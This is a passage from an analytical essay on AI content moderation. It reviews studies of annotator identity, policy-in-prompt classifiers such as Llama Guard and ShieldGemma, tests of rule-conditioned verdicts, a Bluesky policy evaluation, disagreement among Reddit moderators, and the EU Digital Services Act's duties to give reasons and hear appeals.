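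Context changed many of the verdicts. For each of 2,520 statements, the researchers had GPT-4o write one hostile and one harmless Reddit thread around it, and discarded the less realistic threads. In one harmless thread, somebody asks whether "all Asians love kung fu movies". Asian annotators accepted the statement there, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it. Across the dataset, context made group members and outsiders agree more on statements about Asian and Black people and less on statements about the other six groups.

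The researchers tested several systems on 669 items, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the members' label.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), without further training | 64.3% |
| The same, trained on outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| The same, trained on everybody's labels | 74.9% |
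| The same, trained on members' labels | 75.2% |

About 40% of the whole dataset is toxic. If the same is true of the test items, a system that flagged nothing would score about 60%, slightly more than Perspective did.

Training on members' labels rather than everybody's gained only 0.3 percentage points, or two items out of 669, though the paper presents the last row as a reason to prefer members' labels. Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of material at all, since even outsiders' labels added eight points. The statements also come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities, so the results may not carry over to real comments. A site could still have good reasons to listen to members of a targeted group, but this experiment gives little evidence that ignoring everyone else would make its classifier more accurate.

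### A policy in the prompt

The second design, described in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), includes a site's guidelines in the instructions to a language model, sometimes with examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts. An editor who decides to allow mild insults can change a sentence in the guidelines, whereas a site with a trained classifier would have to collect new labels. Policy staff and engineers have to work more closely together, because the wording of the policy directly affects the model's decisions.

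Some companies have trained language models specifically for this job. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) receives a list of forbidden categories with their definitions, followed by the text to check. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, names the category. An operator can replace the list or add examples. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard did about as well without examples as OpenAI's own tool, which was trained on similar data, and better with examples.

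Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech, and outperformed Meta's Llama Guard on public tests. Both companies designed their models mainly to check conversations with AI systems. A newspaper's rules against going off topic or attacking an article's author are quite different.

Hartmann and colleagues object that these models only move the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective. The first point is right, but newspaper editors were already writing the rules, and if a newspaper publishes its prompt, readers can at least criticise it. The second point is more serious, because an unrecorded edit to a prompt can change a site's decisions just as Jigsaw's retraining could.

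An instruction in the prompt that the published rules don't mention, even one as simple as "you are a conservative moderator", could also change a model's decisions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models different ideological personas and had them judge the same items. On one dataset, agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.56 between personas of similar ideology and 0.39 between personas of different ideologies for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters). On another dataset, the gap was much smaller, 0.77 against 0.70.

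### Does the verdict change when the rule does?

Writing a new rule is useful only if the model applies it. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts under three separate rules. One forbade seriously offensive wording but allowed mild, joking or quoted uses. Another forbade hostile intent, and a third forbade practical instructions for causing harm.

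The question "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the rule about intent but not the rule about instructions, because it contains none. Llama 3.1 flagged it under both.

The table shows results on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The last two columns cover only comments that break one of the two rules named, and a model had to get both verdicts right to be counted as correct.

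| Model | Wording rule: accuracy | Hostile comments found | Wording against intent | Intent against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 33% | 74% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 25% | 72% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 58% | 62% | 66% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 61% | 52% | 42% | 31% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last column as evidence that models confuse intent with instructions. But for Gemini, the figure is the same as the share of hostile comments it detected. Hardly any news comments contain instructions for causing harm, so in most of these cases Gemini probably just failed to detect the hostility.

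The distinction between wording and intent matters more to a news site, but the models are worse at drawing it than their results suggest. A model that flagged nearly everything for its wording and nearly nothing for its intent would score well on comments that break only the wording rule. When the two rules agreed on a comment, the models got both verdicts right only 39% to 52% of the time, mainly because they flagged too much for wording. They might well flag the bridge comment for "idiot" even under a rule that allows mild insults.

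The labels under each rule came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rather than from people. It scored every text on six features, such as offensive vocabulary and approval of harm, and formulas turned the scores into verdicts. In a check of 200 texts, the majority of five people agreed with the formulas on 82% of verdicts about wording, 84% about intent and 98% about instructions. Some of the four tested models' apparent mistakes are therefore disputable, but the formulas' errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini missed at least two-thirds of the hostile comments. All four models are now behind the best ones.

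A site can run a similar test before it relies on a prompt. It could write two versions of a rule, collect comments that should pass under one and fail under the other, and check whether the model's verdicts change.

### Policies tested on Bluesky

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested written policies on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky uses an automated service to label self-harm and sexual or violent images, while human moderators decide what is rude, intolerant or threatening. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, compared with 26,000 for Meta's.

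Two of the researchers labelled every post under the policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The table covers 1,000 random posts. Precision is the share of a system's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful posts it found.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, with the policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
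| GPT-5.6, with the policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4, with the policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4, with the policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, with the policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The random sample contained only about 25 harmful posts. Gemini found roughly 16 of them and flagged about 13 harmless posts, while Bluesky found about three and flagged no harmless ones. Gemini's F1 score is much higher, but a platform that strongly prefers not to remove harmless posts might still choose Bluesky's approach. The reference labels came from researchers rather than Bluesky's moderators, and the two groups sometimes disagreed. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers considered 16% harmless.

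Llama Guard 4 improved when given Bluesky's policy, but it was still much worse than Llama 4, the general model Meta developed it from. Training a model on one fixed list of harms seems to make it less able to follow another list. A newspaper may therefore do better with a general model than with a specialized safety model.

Models given only the labels' names and short definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to a quarter. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used those of its automated service, which barely cover rudeness.

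The researchers also tried giving the models past moderation decisions instead of the detailed policy. With typical examples of each label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the policy, but it cost 2.7 times as much. Much of that cost came from processing images, so it might be lower for a newspaper's comments. When the examples were instead the past cases most similar to each new post, the models flagged too much. Nearly all of the examples were violations, so even a harmless post was presented with many similar posts labelled as violations.

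### Agreement between models, and among moderators

Different models usually agreed when given the same policy. On posts that Bluesky had labelled, agreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, and it was higher on the other posts.

Many of the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen were about rudeness. Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe more often than the reverse. Gemma labelled a crude sexual insult to Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of its language. Even with a written policy, two of the researchers who reviewed the cases that only one model had called rude agreed on which decision was better just 40% of the time.

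Models differ more without a shared definition. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences without defining hate speech for them. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score was 0.42 from OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.94 from Mistral's. These scores are not strictly comparable, because some systems report confidence and others rate how hateful a text is, so a site can't keep its old threshold when it switches systems.

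A model can also disagree with moderators because the moderators disagree among themselves. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, moderators had taken contradictory actions on the same item. Moderators often disagreed about trolling and organised raids by outsiders, where intent is hard to judge.

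Almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot. When a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, the human nearly always restored something the bot had removed. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots. But some communities may have used removal to hold comments for review, in which case the system was working as intended. The actions all date from before December 2022, so the bots were mostly simple filters.

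The researchers also tested language models on 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed. The models matched the moderators' final decisions less often on disputed cases, and matched decisions to remove content more consistently than decisions to approve it. A newspaper that used such a model for its moderators' hardest decisions would be relying on it where it is least reliable.

None of these tests measured whether the errors affect some speakers more than others. A model can still penalise African American English even if the policy it follows never mentions dialect.

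### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of what a community values. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of this, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

The Act requires any hosting service (one that stores what its users post) to give reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a comment for being illegal or against its terms. The service must name the law or term, explain why the comment breaks it, disclose any use of automation and tell the commenter how to challenge the decision.

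A jury's verdict would not meet this requirement on its own. "Eight of 12 predicted jurors found your comment toxic" includes no rule and no explanation of what was wrong with the comment. A language model given a written policy can cite a rule, but the citation may be a poor explanation. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to support their decisions with passages from Bluesky's policy, Gemma never cited half of the policy's 177 rules. Where the models disagreed, two researchers reviewed their citations and agreed on which were better only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.25).

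Online platforms, which also spread users' posts to the public, have further duties. They must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the response, which cannot be fully automated. A commenter can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision is not binding. The Act exempts most small companies from these additional duties.

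These rights do little for someone whose comment a quality ranking places 400th. The platform owes the writer a statement of reasons only if it demoted the comment for breaking a rule or the law. Otherwise, it only has to describe the main criteria of its ranking in its terms and conditions.

Newspapers have lighter obligations. A service is not an online platform if spreading users' posts is only a minor, ancillary feature of another service, and the Act's introduction gives a newspaper's comment section as a possible example. The newspaper would still have the duties of a hosting service. If a European newspaper took down the bridge comment for calling someone an idiot, it would probably have to tell the writer why, but the Act would not oblige it to hear an appeal.
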